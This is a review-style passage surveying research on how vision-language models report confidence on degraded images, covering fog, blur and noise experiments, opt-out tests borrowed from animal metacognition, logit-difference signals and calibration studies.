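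The models couldn't work out the answers without seeing the object. Their accuracy was 24–30% on the grey image, close to chance, and 25–29% in another control that paired the original question with a clear photograph of a different scene. The size of the box and the list of options therefore revealed little about the answer. Even so, the average confidence of the four models that stated one ranged from 65% to 99% on the grey image.

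The photographs of the wrong scene could also provide a harder test of self-monitoring, because they are sharp but don't contain the object in question. Fauzan and Surya report only accuracy for these photographs, so their results don't show whether the models detected that the object was missing.

### Declining to answer in fog

When the extra option was that the image was too unclear, the four confident models began choosing it at about the right fog level. At a visibility of 7.8 metres, where their accuracy was 31–41%, they declined 85–97% of the questions. W ranged from −0.21 to −0.06, which means that declining reached its halfway point in slightly thinner fog than accuracy did.

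Some of this caution was excessive. At 15.6 metres, Qwen3-VL-4B declined 64% of the questions, but it got 74% of all the questions right when it had to choose an answer. These shares add up to 138%, so the model declined at least 38% of the questions when it would have got them right, though a few of those answers would have been lucky guesses. SmolVLM2 declined 96% of the questions even when the images were clear, so its refusals in fog carry almost no information.

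The wording of the option to decline also affected some models more than others. Qwen3-VL-2B declined 53% of the questions at 7.8 metres when the option was "I don't know", and 85% when the option mentioned the unclear image. In a second set of images, which imitated the way clear water absorbs light, Qwen3-VL-2B never chose "I don't know" for more than 30% of the questions. Gemma-4-E2B's rate hardly changed with the wording.

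On a yes-or-no task, the same models rarely declined to answer. Fauzan and Surya asked whether the object in the box was, for example, a car, and the question named the right object half the time. At 7.8 metres, the four confident models chose "too unclear" for at most 10% of the questions. In the densest fog, they answered "no" to nearly everything and so were right half the time, but they assigned their answers probabilities of 92–100%.

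In signal detection terms, the models' sensitivity had fallen to about zero and their criterion had moved all the way towards "no". They may have answered "no" partly because of how they read the question, since "no" could mean that no car is visible there. Fauzan and Surya therefore consider the four-option task the better test of confidence. But InternVL3.5-2B's stated confidence tracked the fog much better on the yes-or-no task, where it fell from 94% to 40% as the fog thickened. A model can therefore report its uncertainty on one form of question but fail to report it on another about the same object.

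These results come from small models and artificial fog, with no human comparison, but they show how easily a standard test can miss the problem. Fauzan and Surya calculated that the five fog levels in a widely used software package correspond to typical visibilities from 110 metres down to 55. At all five levels, the models' accuracy stayed within five points of its clear-image value. A study that used only those levels would find the models accurate and confident, and would miss what happens in thicker fog.

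### Noise, blur and compression

Larger commercial models from 2023 and 2024 also stayed too confident on damaged images. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images with random noise, blur or the blocky distortion caused by heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels. The questions included 36 easy ones about everyday photographs, 29 deliberately tricky ones and 13 counting tasks.

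On the easy questions, the models' accuracy fell slightly as image damage increased, while their average confidence stayed fairly stable and was always higher than their accuracy. On the tricky questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened clearly for every model and every kind of damage. In one example, GPT-4V correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With moderate noise added to the image, it said, again with 95% confidence, that there was nothing unusual on the sheep.

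Confidence changed in some cases. Claude 3 Opus recognised a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto, but placed the scene at Lake Como in Italy once the blur became severe. Its confidence fell as the blur increased, but never below 60%.

In the counting tasks, models had to give a range with a 95% chance of containing the true number. Their ranges contained it less than 25% of the time in most conditions, and about as rarely when the images were undamaged. Their best guesses were often fairly close, but the ranges around them were much too narrow.

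With only 36 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so differences between individual levels mean little. The general pattern is more convincing because it appeared across models and kinds of damage.

The models sometimes declined to answer questions about badly damaged images, and Borszukovszki and colleagues left those refusals out of both accuracy and confidence. Stated confidence can therefore miss much of a model's caution unless the refusal rate is reported with it. If a model refused 26 of the 36 questions and answered the other ten with 90% confidence, its average confidence would still be 90%. GPT-4V refused most often on blurred images and on the tricky questions. It also had the lowest calibration error, perhaps partly because it avoided questions it would have got wrong.

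A refusal doesn't always mean that the model detected an unreadable image. Eight of Gemini's refusals came from safety settings that blocked the image, probably because heavy distortion made a harmless photograph look explicit. The models also detected some kinds of damage more readily than others. They often detected heavy blur but sometimes mistook random noise for the dots of a pointillist painting, an error that leaves a model no obvious reason to lower its confidence.

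### Stated confidence as testimony

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* (2026) objects to judging stated confidence mainly by calibration. Calibration suits measurements, such as answer probability, but the paper argues that when a model writes that it is 95% sure, it is giving testimony, like a witness reporting what they saw. We judge witnesses partly by their reasons and by how they respond to grounds for doubt.

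On this view, a trustworthy model must meet three standards. Its confidence should respond to defeaters, facts that undermine a reason for believing something. For example, a witness who says a car was red should become less sure after learning that the street lighting was red. The model's confidence should also fit the reasons it gives, and its words should agree with what the image shows.

The paper illustrates this with a small test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model classified 30 images under four conditions: added noise, partly hidden objects, text that challenged its answer, and pressure that offered no new reason for doubt. It gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but when the damage to the image was mild, its stated confidence stayed near the maximum even as the evidence it cited became weaker.

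The idea of testimony includes the model's explanation of its answer, which calibration leaves out. If a model writes that only a faint outline is visible and then reports 98% confidence, a reader can see the conflict without knowing the right answer. This is useful to someone who has the model's text but not the image.

Anyone relying on a model's account of what it sees still has to check how often that account is right. A model can give detailed reasons and respond politely to every objection, yet be wrong half the time. It could also learn to sound reliable, for instance by lowering its confidence whenever it mentions blur, without getting better at recognising its errors.

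We also need to know a model's accuracy to judge how much its confidence should fall. In Fauzan and Surya's lightest fog, the images were visibly worse, but Qwen3-VL-4B still answered 99% of the questions correctly, so a confidence of 95% was reasonable and a sharp drop would have been a mistake. Likewise, high confidence on mildly damaged images counts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 only if the damage also made it less accurate. The paper reports that the model was overconfident overall, which supports its conclusion, but 30 images are too few to show how closely confidence matched accuracy in each of the four conditions.

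Most of these standards can be measured. An experimenter can test how a model responds to defeaters by comparing the drop in confidence with the drop in accuracy at each level of image damage. Confidence should not change under pressure that adds no new evidence. The testimony argument is better understood as a reason to add tests than as a reason to stop measuring calibration.

### The opt-out test

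Psychologists can't ask animals how confident they are, so they measure whether the animals decline to answer. In the opt-out test, an animal faces a series of problems that vary in difficulty, such as telling two similar stimuli apart, and can answer or decline each one. In the version that *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024) describes, declining brings a fixed reward and a correct answer brings a larger one. Many experiments also penalise wrong answers.

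The pay-offs determine how sure an animal should be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and declining earns nothing. With a probability p of being right, the average pay-off for answering is:

p − 3 × (1 − p)

This is above zero only if p, the chance of being right, is more than 75%, so an animal that can monitor its own uncertainty should answer above that threshold and decline otherwise.

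Watson separates this ability from bias, a general readiness to decline. SmolVLM2's refusals on clear images are an extreme case of bias. Researchers test animals for monitoring by looking at which problems they decline. An animal that monitors itself should decline more often when the problem is hard. It should also be more accurate on problems it chooses to answer than on problems it has to answer. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes an experiment in which rhesus macaques passed the second test on a memory task. Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* reports that the longer a dolphin hesitated between two answers, the more likely it was to press a third lever that let it skip the problem.

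An animal can pass both tests without monitoring anything, however. With the pay-offs above, suppose it learns from experience what answering usually earns for each kind of stimulus:

| Difference between the stimuli | Accuracy | Average pay-off for answering | Learned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 95% | +0.80 | Answer |
| Medium | 80% | +0.20 | Answer |
| Small | 60% | −0.60 | Decline |

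The animal declines only the hardest problems. If the three kinds of problem are equally common, it is right on 87.5% of the problems it chooses to answer and 78% when it has to answer them all. The animal has only learned that one kind of stimulus tends to lead to a bad outcome, although both results look like self-monitoring. *Research on animal metacognition* supports this argument with a formal model that uses ordinary learning principles and meets both criteria in most of the tasks researchers had used.

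Looking within a single level of difficulty can distinguish the two explanations. In the table, the animal that follows a learned rule answers every medium problem and gets 80% right. An animal with access to its own uncertainty would decline the medium problems on which its evidence happened to be weak, and would get more than 80% of the others right.

Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, review other controls. Some experimenters switch to new tasks and stimuli to see whether the animal still declines the right problems. Others give all the rewards and penalties at the end of a block, so the animal can't easily learn which stimulus led to which result. An animal may also decline simply because neither answer attracts it strongly, which is called response competition. Experimenters can rule this out by having the animal answer first and then bet on its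 answer. Subias and colleagues conclude that simple learning can't fully explain the results for great apes and some macaques, though the evidence for capuchin monkeys is unclear. They also point out that people use external cues to judge their own knowledge, so an animal that uses such cues may still have metacognition.

In *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025) gave the opt-out test to VLMs and to agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards and penalties). The systems had to distinguish two stimuli that varied in similarity, and could decline to choose. Voudouris and colleagues measured how often the systems declined at each level of similarity and found "some limited evidence" that they monitored their own uncertainty. The work was published as a short abstract without figures,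 so it is hard to say how strong the effect was. A learned response to difficult stimuli would also make a system decline more often as the stimuli become more alike, which is the main measure used here.

The refusals in Fauzan and Surya's fog experiment are open to a similar objection. The experiment gave no rewards, but the models may have learned during training that phrases like "too unclear" go with hazy pictures. They could then choose that option by recognising fog, without judging whether they could identify the object. Their reaction to the wording and the number of questions that Qwen3-VL-4B declined but could have answered both fit this explanation.

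Response competition is a less likely explanation, because it would require the four ordinary options to have similar probabilities, so that the option to decline could win without a high probability. When that option was absent, the preferred answer of the four confident models still had an average probability of 68–84% in the densest fog. The option to decline therefore usually replaced an answer that the model had strongly favoured.

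For every question, Fauzan and Surya recorded the model's answer when it had to choose and whether it declined when allowed to. Another researcher could compare the accuracy of the forced answers on accepted and declined questions at a single fog level to help determine why the model declined. If accuracy was the same on both, the model was probably reacting to the fog in general. If accuracy was clearly higher on the accepted questions, declining reflected something about how well the model had seen each object. The model could still have been relying on a visible cue, such as the object's distance, but its refusals would be much more useful.

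Even a simple fog detector is better than no warning for someone who has to rely on a model. But it may not respond to unfamiliar kinds of image damage, or to a sharp image that lacks the necessary detail.

### Questions that the image cannot answer

Benchmarks of unanswerable questions test some of these other cases. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on VizWiz, a collection of photographs blind people took and questions they asked about them. Many of the photographs are blurred, dark or badly framed. Ten people answered each question, and annotators recorded likely reasons when the answers differed. Wang and colleagues used these reasons to select 150 questions with poor images and 122 in which the image lacked the necessary evidence or the question could refer to several things. They also selected a set without such problems.

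They then tested whether various uncertainty scores were higher for the problem questions. One score, semantic entropy, measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question several times and its answers are grouped by meaning. Here the AUROC measures how well the score separates problem questions from normal ones, not right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Poor image | Missing evidence or ambiguous question |
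|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.81 | 0.75 |

These scores look good, but Wang and colleagues found that some may simply reflect the length of the answer. For example, a model might answer a normal question with one word and a question about a blurred label with a full sentence. The sentence has a lower total probability because it contains more words, even if the model is fully confident in it.

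The scores were also much worse at predicting errors than at detecting problem questions. Wang and colleagues altered images and questions that a model had answered correctly, then checked whether uncertainty rose more when the new answer was wrong. They found only a weak link. A score can therefore indicate that something is wrong with an image without indicating whether the problem has affected the answer.

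Whether models decline to answer depends heavily on the prompt. Fauzan and Surya conclude from earlier benchmarks that VLMs rarely decline by default. But Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, found that telling models to decline when uncertain made them far more reliable on ordinary photographs, with near-perfect results in several settings.

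The same instruction failed on specialist tasks such as classifying galaxies by shape. Wang and Nalisnick attribute this to the models' lack of specialist knowledge, which left them unable to estimate their uncertainty reliably. Learning to be careful with blurred pictures does not help a model when a galaxy image is sharp. To predict where declining will work, they suggest having a model write several captions for the same image and measuring how much the captions differ, which can be done without knowing the correct answers.

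## Does a model hold a better signal of its errors than the one it states?

In several small VLMs, answer probability separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, though some of the published evidence for this is based on very few errors. Answer probability can also stay high when an image is too poor to support any answer.

### The scores behind an answer

Before a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, it gives each token a raw score, or logit. If a question has only two possible answers, subtracting one answer's logit from the other's gives the logit difference. Its sign shows which answer the model prefers, and its size shows how strong the preference is. When the probabilities of the two answers add up to one, the answer probability follows directly from the size of the logit difference, D:

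answer probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%.

In signal detection theory, one noisy number determines both which answer an observer gives and how likely that answer is to be right. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked whether the logit difference behaves like such a number. If it does, anyone who can read it could in principle work out the model's chance of being right. The logit difference might instead be a cruder score that also reflects things unrelated to the question, such as a tendency to favour a particular word.

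Kumaran and colleagues used three simple visual tasks. In the contrast task, the model had to choose which of two patches of random texture had the higher contrast. In the size task, it had to choose the larger of two circles. In the shape task, it had to call a figure somewhere between a square and a circle either angular or round. A program controlled how strongly each image favoured one answer, which they call stimulus strength. Three open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B, answered immediately with a single word or letter. Gemini 3 Flash, which reasons before it answers, did only the contrast task. A reasoning model's logits become extreme once it has written down an answer, so the researchers cut the reasoning off at 90% of its length and read the logits there.

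At each stimulus strength, Kumaran and colleagues made many images that differed only in irrelevant details, such as the exact texture of the patches or small shifts in the circles' positions. This variation took the place of the noise in human vision.

### Four predictions

Suppose an observer's evidence is the stimulus strength plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the average strength of that evidence when the observer answers correctly and when it doesn't.

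| Stimulus strength | Wrong answers | Average evidence when right | Average evidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

As images get easier, the average evidence behind correct answers grows and that behind errors shrinks. An easy image leads to an error only if noise pushes the evidence past zero to the wrong side, and noise rarely pushes it far past. On a graph, the two averages start together and spread apart, a pattern psychologists call the folded X.

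If the logit difference works like this observer's evidence, it should pass four tests. The model should choose an answer more often the more strongly the image favours it. The logit difference should move steadily from negative to positive as the image shifts from favouring one answer to favouring the other. Among images with equally strong evidence, answers with a larger logit difference should be right more often. The size of the logit difference should also follow the folded X. Many crude preference scores would pass the first two tests, so the last two provide most of the evidence.

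Qwen2.5-VL-7B behaved as predicted in all three tasks. In the contrast task, the size of its logit difference separated right answers from wrong ones with a type-2 AUROC of 0.91. Stimulus strength, the experimenters' measure of difficulty, scored 0.86 alone, and the two together scored 0.93, so the logits contained information about individual answers that stimulus strength did not. As the difference in contrast grew, the logit difference rose steeply on correct answers and fell slightly on errors.

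The other models gave similar results, except that Gemma 3's logit difference stayed flat on errors in the contrast task. Kumaran and colleagues left out Gemma 4's results on the size task because the model was right only 51% of the time.

A simple bias can produce some of these results. In the size task, Qwen rarely answered "below". The lower circle had to be about 6% wider before the model chose it half the time. An observer with this bias and no noise would wrongly answer "above" with fairly strong evidence when the lower circle is 1% wider, and with weak evidence when it is 5% wider. When the upper circle is wider, the observer would always be right, and its evidence would grow with the difference. Its results would form a folded X, and for a given size difference its correct answers would have stronger evidence than its errors, even though it has no noise that varies from image to image.

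Kumaran and colleagues repeated the equal-strength comparison for Gemma 3, which had a similar bias, around the model's own midpoint. Answers with larger logit differences were still correct more often. The objection is also weak for tasks where the bias was small compared with the variation between images. These include Qwen's contrast and shape tasks and both Gemma models' shape tasks, and all four show the folded X.

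Passing the tests doesn't make a signal very useful. Kumaran and colleagues also asked Qwen which of two cities had more inhabitants, a question it had to answer from memory. The logit difference again behaved as predicted and accurately reflected the model's evidence, but that evidence was poor, so the signal's type-2 AUROC was only 0.59.

The study didn't ask for stated confidence. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* looked for the folded X in GPT-4's stated confidence on 60 questions. GPT-4's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less than people's did, and the pattern changed with the number of answer options.

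### Withholding answers

Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether Qwen's behaviour followed its logits. After the model had answered a contrast question, they showed it the image and its answer again and let it give the answer to the user or withhold it. In the prompt, they told it to withhold the answer if it didn't think the chance of being correct was 60%, "although this will disappoint the user".

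Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers. The table shows what that means for 1,000 answers.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Given to the user | 123 | fewer than 1 |
| Withheld | 800 | 77 |

The model was very good at picking out a set of safe answers: 99.95% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 92.2% of all its answers. But it withheld 800 correct answers along with 77 wrong ones, so 91.2% of the withheld answers were correct, far above the 60% in its instructions.

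A threshold of 60% makes sense if a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1.5. Under that scoring, giving all 1,000 answers would score 922 − 1.5 × 78 = 805 points, while Qwen's policy scores about 123.

Kumaran and colleagues call the policy near-optimal, but they mean only the choice of which answers to withhold. They compared Qwen with a rule that withholds the answers with the smallest logit differences, and the two agreed on 91.6% of the images. But Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers, and two unrelated policies that each withheld that many would agree on about 78% of the images by chance. If the rule withheld as many answers as Qwen did, about two thirds of the answers Qwen gave were among those with the largest logit differences. Qwen's ranking of its answers was therefore good, but its threshold for withholding them was in the wrong place.

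Qwen's decisions lose most of the information in the logits because the threshold is misplaced. The decisions, treated as a two-level confidence rating, have a type-2 AUROC of 0.57, while the logit difference scored 0.91 in the main contrast experiment. Anyone with access to the logits and a set of images with known answers could choose a better threshold without retraining the model.

The 60% in the prompt probably didn't work as a probability. Kumaran and colleagues chose it after trying other prompts, because more permissive ones led Qwen to answer nearly every time and stricter ones led it to withhold nearly every time. They needed a mixture to study what the decision depended on. The logit difference predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for stimulus strength. Among images of similar strength, Qwen still withheld more often when the logit difference was small.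 The usual worry about opt-out tests is that a model only declines images that look difficult, but in this task Qwen was doing more than that.

### Strong evidence and reliable evidence

The contrast, size and shape tasks leave open whether the logit difference allows for the quality of the image. Evidence can be strong but unreliable. Suppose a patch of stripes tilts left or right, and an observer's evidence is centred at −1 for left and 1 for right. In a clear image the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and in a blurred one it has a standard deviation of 2. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, evidence of strength x gives these odds that the chosen answer is right, with σ for the standard deviation of the noise:

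log odds = 2x / σ²

An answer based on evidence of strength 1 has an 88% chance of being right in the clear image but only a 62% chance in the blurred one. An observer that accounts for reliability lowers its confidence accordingly in the blurred image, while one that reports only the strength of its evidence is equally confident in both.

Within a single level of blur, these two observers rank their answers in the same order, so both pass all four tests that Kumaran and colleagues used. The researchers acknowledge that the logit difference could correspond to a probability of being right or only to the raw strength of the evidence, and that their experiments can't distinguish these possibilities.

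Other work shows that the folded X pattern is weak evidence about where confidence comes from. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* calculated confidence from network outputs by seven rules, and all seven produced the pattern. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) simulated observers whose confidence directly copies the evidence behind the choice and observers that assess the choice separately, and both kinds produced the pattern.

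A good confidence signal can lack the folded X. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, simulated an ideal observer that can also judge how clear each stimulus is. They compare it to a driver who can't quite make out a traffic light and is more cautious because they can see heavy rain in the way. When this observer judges clarity well, its confidence rises with clarity on both correct answers and errors.

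This makes the last experiment by Kumaran and colleagues hard to interpret. They blurred computer-generated scenes of simple objects and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemini 3 Flash whether two groups contained the same number of objects, or whether a particular object was present. The AUROCs measure how well the blur level, alone and combined with the logit difference, predicted whether an answer was right.

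| Model and question | Accuracy | Blur alone | Blur and logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, equal numbers | 74% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Gemini, equal numbers | 73% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Qwen, object present | 76% | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Gemini, object present | 72% | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The logit difference added some information in every case, but not much. Gemini's results are more convincing than Qwen's. Qwen said "yes" so readily that the researchers kept only the questions whose correct answer was "yes". On those questions every "yes" is right and every "no" is wrong, so a model that is just more confident when it says "yes" would appear to detect its own errors.

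The folded X disappeared because, as the scenes got clearer, the logit difference rose on correct answers but stayed roughly flat or rose slightly on errors. This could mean that the logits no longer reflect the evidence in an orderly way, or that the models partly allow for blur. Kumaran and colleagues don't draw either conclusion.

To settle this, an experiment would have to vary strength and reliability separately. It could show striped patches at several degrees of tilt, each with several levels of blur, collect thousands of answers for each combination, and compare accuracy at the same logit difference. Answers with a logit difference of 2, for example, should be right equally often at every level of blur if the logits account for reliability, but less often as blur increases if the logits reflect only strength. The same comparison works for stated confidence, with a rating in place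 of the logit difference.

Xue, Fung and Rahnev (2026), in *Stimulus reliability but not boundary distance manipulations violate the folded-X pattern*, used a suitable set of images that combined three degrees of tilt with three levels of contrast. Greater tilt made people more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong, a pattern called the folded X. Higher contrast made them more confident in both cases. People also relied on contrast too much. They were more confident about clear patches with a small tilt than about faint patches with a large tilt, although they judged the faint patches more accurately. Xue and colleagues also trained 30 small neural networks on the same kind of images and used the size of each network's output as its confidence, much as Kumaran and colleagues used the logit difference. The networks showed the folded X for both tilt and contrast,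 but they had only four layers, so a VLM may behave differently.

People are an imperfect standard here as well. In *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, Adler and Ma (2018) varied the orientation and clarity of patterns independently. A model of confidence that ignored clarity fitted the data badly, but a model that used clarity ideally also fitted worse than simple rules of thumb. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, found even less adjustment for difficulty. People required about the same strength of evidence to give a high confidence rating whether the images were hard or easy, even when they knew the difficulty in advance.

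The fog study suggests that the answer probabilities of small VLMs don't properly account for dense fog, since they fell much less than they should have.

### The two signals on damaged photographs

Ferdous directly compared stated confidence with answer probability on 100 food photographs. Each photograph appeared in its original form and with six kinds of damage at three levels each, making 19 versions. The kinds of damage were compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation, and shrinking followed by enlargement. SmolVLM, one of the two models, gave a readable confidence in only one of 15 trial attempts, so the comparison covers only Qwen2-VL-2B. The table gives some of that model's type-2 AUROCs.

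| Photographs | Wrong answers out of 100 | Stated confidence | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strongest motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Medium low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strongest glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strongest low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The figures for the original photographs depend on a single error. An AUROC of 0.92 means that this wrong answer had a lower probability than about 91 of the 99 correct ones. If answer probability were unrelated to correctness, the AUROC would still be that high about 9% of the time.

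Ferdous reports a 95% interval of 0.86–0.97 for this figure, calculated by resampling the same 100 answers. Only one of those answers is wrong, so each resample contains either that error, sometimes repeated, or no error. The interval therefore can't show how much the result would change if the model made different errors. The model also made exactly one error on each of the four sets of photographs that Ferdous singles out as showing a statistically robust difference between the two signals.

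Seven other sets, with five to 13 errors each, provide better evidence. Answer probability scored higher than stated confidence on all seven (0.85–0.97 versus 0.50–0.88). But the sets are versions of the same 100 photographs, so a few difficult dishes may account for many of the errors.

Answer probability lost its advantage on the darkest photographs, which accounted for over half of the model's 143 errors. Stated confidence scored slightly higher there, though the difference is well within the margin of error. SmolVLM's answer probability also did poorly where errors were common, scoring 0.54 on the darkest photographs (58 errors) and 0.67 under the strongest glare (26 errors).

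### Larger models and 4-bit precision

*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), a follow-up, used the same photographs to study two ways of fitting a model into limited memory. You can choose a smaller model, or store each of the model's numbers less precisely, in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. The table gives averages over the 19 versions.

| | Qwen2-VL-2B, 16-bit | Qwen2-VL-2B, 4-bit | Qwen2-VL-7B, 4-bit |
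|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% | 94% |
| Replies with a readable confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC of answer probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Ferdous concludes that the gap between the two signals widens as models grow. In the 4-bit versions, the gap was 0.19 for the small model and 0.29 for the larger one. But the 16-bit version of the small model had a gap of 0.39, which is wider than the larger model's 4-bit gap. The study did not include a 16-bit version of the larger model, so it can't show how the gap changes with size at 16-bit precision.

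The drop from 0.95 to 0.80 in the small model's answer probability may also come partly from how Ferdous measured it. The prompt asked for a line beginning with "Answer:" and a line with the confidence. When a model followed this format, Ferdous averaged the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. When it replied with only the name of a dish, Ferdous averaged over the whole reply. A bare reply can start with a low-probability token because much of the probability went to "Answer:", whether or not the model recognised the dish. The 4-bit version of the small model left out its confidence in about a third of its replies, far more often than the others, so this would affect it most.

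The two studies also differ in how often the 16-bit Qwen2-VL-2B was right on the darkest photographs, which was 22% of the time in the first and 60% in the second. Yet both used the same model, photographs, damage settings and prompt, and in both the model always chose its most likely next token.

A change in scoring may explain part of the difference. The second study counts a bare "Beignets" as a correct answer, and Ferdous warns that reading only the line marked "Answer:" would make some models look less accurate than they are. But a bare reply includes no stated confidence, and only about 1% of this model's 1,900 replies in the second study, or roughly 19, were missing it. Even if all of those were about the darkest photographs, they would account for only half of the 38-point gap.

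Until someone explains the rest, the 22% figure is unreliable, and so is the claim that the model was only guessing in the dark. The AUROCs for those photographs are also doubtful, because they depend on which answers count as wrong. An average stated confidence of 87% would still be far too high for a model that is right 60% of the time.

Answer probability is still a better signal of error than stated confidence for the Qwen2-VL models on moderately damaged photographs. The larger model gives the best single comparison because it made about 20 errors on the darkest photographs and always stated a confidence. Its answer probability scored 0.89 on those photographs, while its stated confidence scored no more than 0.56 at any level of low light.

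Ferdous also ran a test that comes close to comparing accuracy at the same logit difference. For each 4-bit model, Ferdous set a threshold on answer probability so that the model would answer for 90% of the original photographs, then applied the same threshold to the damaged ones.

| Model | Photographs | Answered | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Original | 90% | 98% |
| 2B | Strongest low light | 48% | 88% |
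| 2B | Strongest glare | 65% | 82% |
| 7B | Original | 90% | 100% |
| 7B | Strongest low light | 39% | 100% |
| 7B | Strongest glare | 44% | 100% |

For the small model, a high answer probability was a less reliable sign of a correct answer on damaged photographs than on clear ones. For the larger model it seems to have stayed as reliable, and the model answered fewer questions when the photographs were poor. But the last two rows have about 40 answers each, so seeing no errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

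### When answer probability is too high

On hard questions, a model's stated confidence and answer probability can both be far above its accuracy. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested language models on difficult text questions with ten options, which they answered correctly 16–29% of the time. Their average stated confidence was 25–60 percentage points above their average answer probability. Answer probability was still badly calibrated: for Gemma-3-4B, its expected calibration error was 0.50, compared with 0.78 for stated confidence.

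A VLM can also reach a high answer probability without using the image, and then neither signal is likely to give a warning. Zhang tested an additional signal for such cases by measuring how far the next-token probabilities shift when the relevant part of the image is blurred. A small shift suggests that the answer didn't depend on that part. Across six models and three sets of questions about pictures, answer probability alone was the best guide to errors in ten of the 18 combinations. In seven of the others, a mixture of signals was best.

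How well the blur test works depends on the model and the question. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, low sensitivity to blur predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.85 on mathematics problems and 0.87 on science problems, though these figures come from only 34 and 46 questions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AUROC on the mathematics problems was 0.29, meaning that the answers that depended most on the image were more often wrong. Zhang suggests that this weaker model mostly failed at the reasoning, and that using the image didn't help it.

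### Do models give a noisy image less weight?

A model could allow for a poor image in its answers without ever reporting doubt. Suppose it has to estimate a length and receives both a picture and a description in text. If the two sources make independent errors and neither is biased, the best linear combination weights each source by the inverse of its error variance:

weight of the image = (1/σ²_image) / (1/σ²_image + 1/σ²_text)

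If estimates from the text are typically off by 0.1 and estimates from the image by 0.2, the image should get 20% of the weight. If blur doubles the image error to 0.4, the image's weight should fall to 6%. People combine sight and touch in roughly this way.

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested whether models do the same. Its benchmark, BayesBench, has three tasks with images: locating a marker on a line, estimating the ratio of two lines' lengths, and estimating the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. Nine models did each task with text alone, with an image alone and with both. Comparing the three sets of answers shows how much weight the models gave each source. The models had to reply with just a number, so they had little or no chance to reason about the image's quality.

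In the task with two lines, many of the models gave the image less weight when it was blurred. Something in these models therefore responds to how reliable an image is and affects their answers even when nobody asks about confidence. This doesn't show that the same information reaches their stated confidence, which Ma and colleagues didn't measure.

Their overall consistency score is weaker evidence. It counts how often a model relies more on its prior expectations when it should, but only two of the five changes they tested involve blurring the image. The others add hints to the prompt or show the model more of its earlier trials. The score also ignores the size of the shift and gives full marks for no shift. Even so, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored −2.0 out of 5 on the two-line task and 5.0 on the marker task, so the behaviour can vary widely within one model.

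Accurate models don't always weight their sources well. GPT-5 Mini solved the path task almost perfectly from text, with an error of 0.01 on a scale where always guessing the middle value scores 1. From the image alone, its error was 0.2, the lowest of the nine models but 20 times its error from text. By the formula above, the image should have received about 0.25% of the weight. But when GPT-5 Mini had both sources, adding the image moved its answers away from its nearly perfect text-only answers.

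## Does a model know in advance which kinds of images it will misread?

Suppose an overseer has to divide scanned forms, charts and photographs of crowds among two vision-language models and a person. Confidence ratings on single answers come too late, because the overseer has to assign the work before seeing any answers. It would help if each model could predict, for example, that it will read print well but miscount crowds.

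In *The future of metacognition research*, Katyal and Fleming (2024) distinguish local metacognition, a judgement about a single answer, from global metacognition, a judgement about performance over a longer period. The global kind is close to what the psychologist John Flavell called metacognitive knowledge in 1979. It includes beliefs about tasks ("I am better at tennis than at golf") and about people ("I am better at tennis than my brother").

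A model can be good at judging which of its answers are wrong but bad at predicting which kinds of question it will get wrong most often, or the reverse. For example, it may give lower confidence to the counting questions it gets wrong, yet fail to predict that it counts worse than it reads. Or it may correctly predict that it will get 60% of counting questions right, but be unable to tell which ones.

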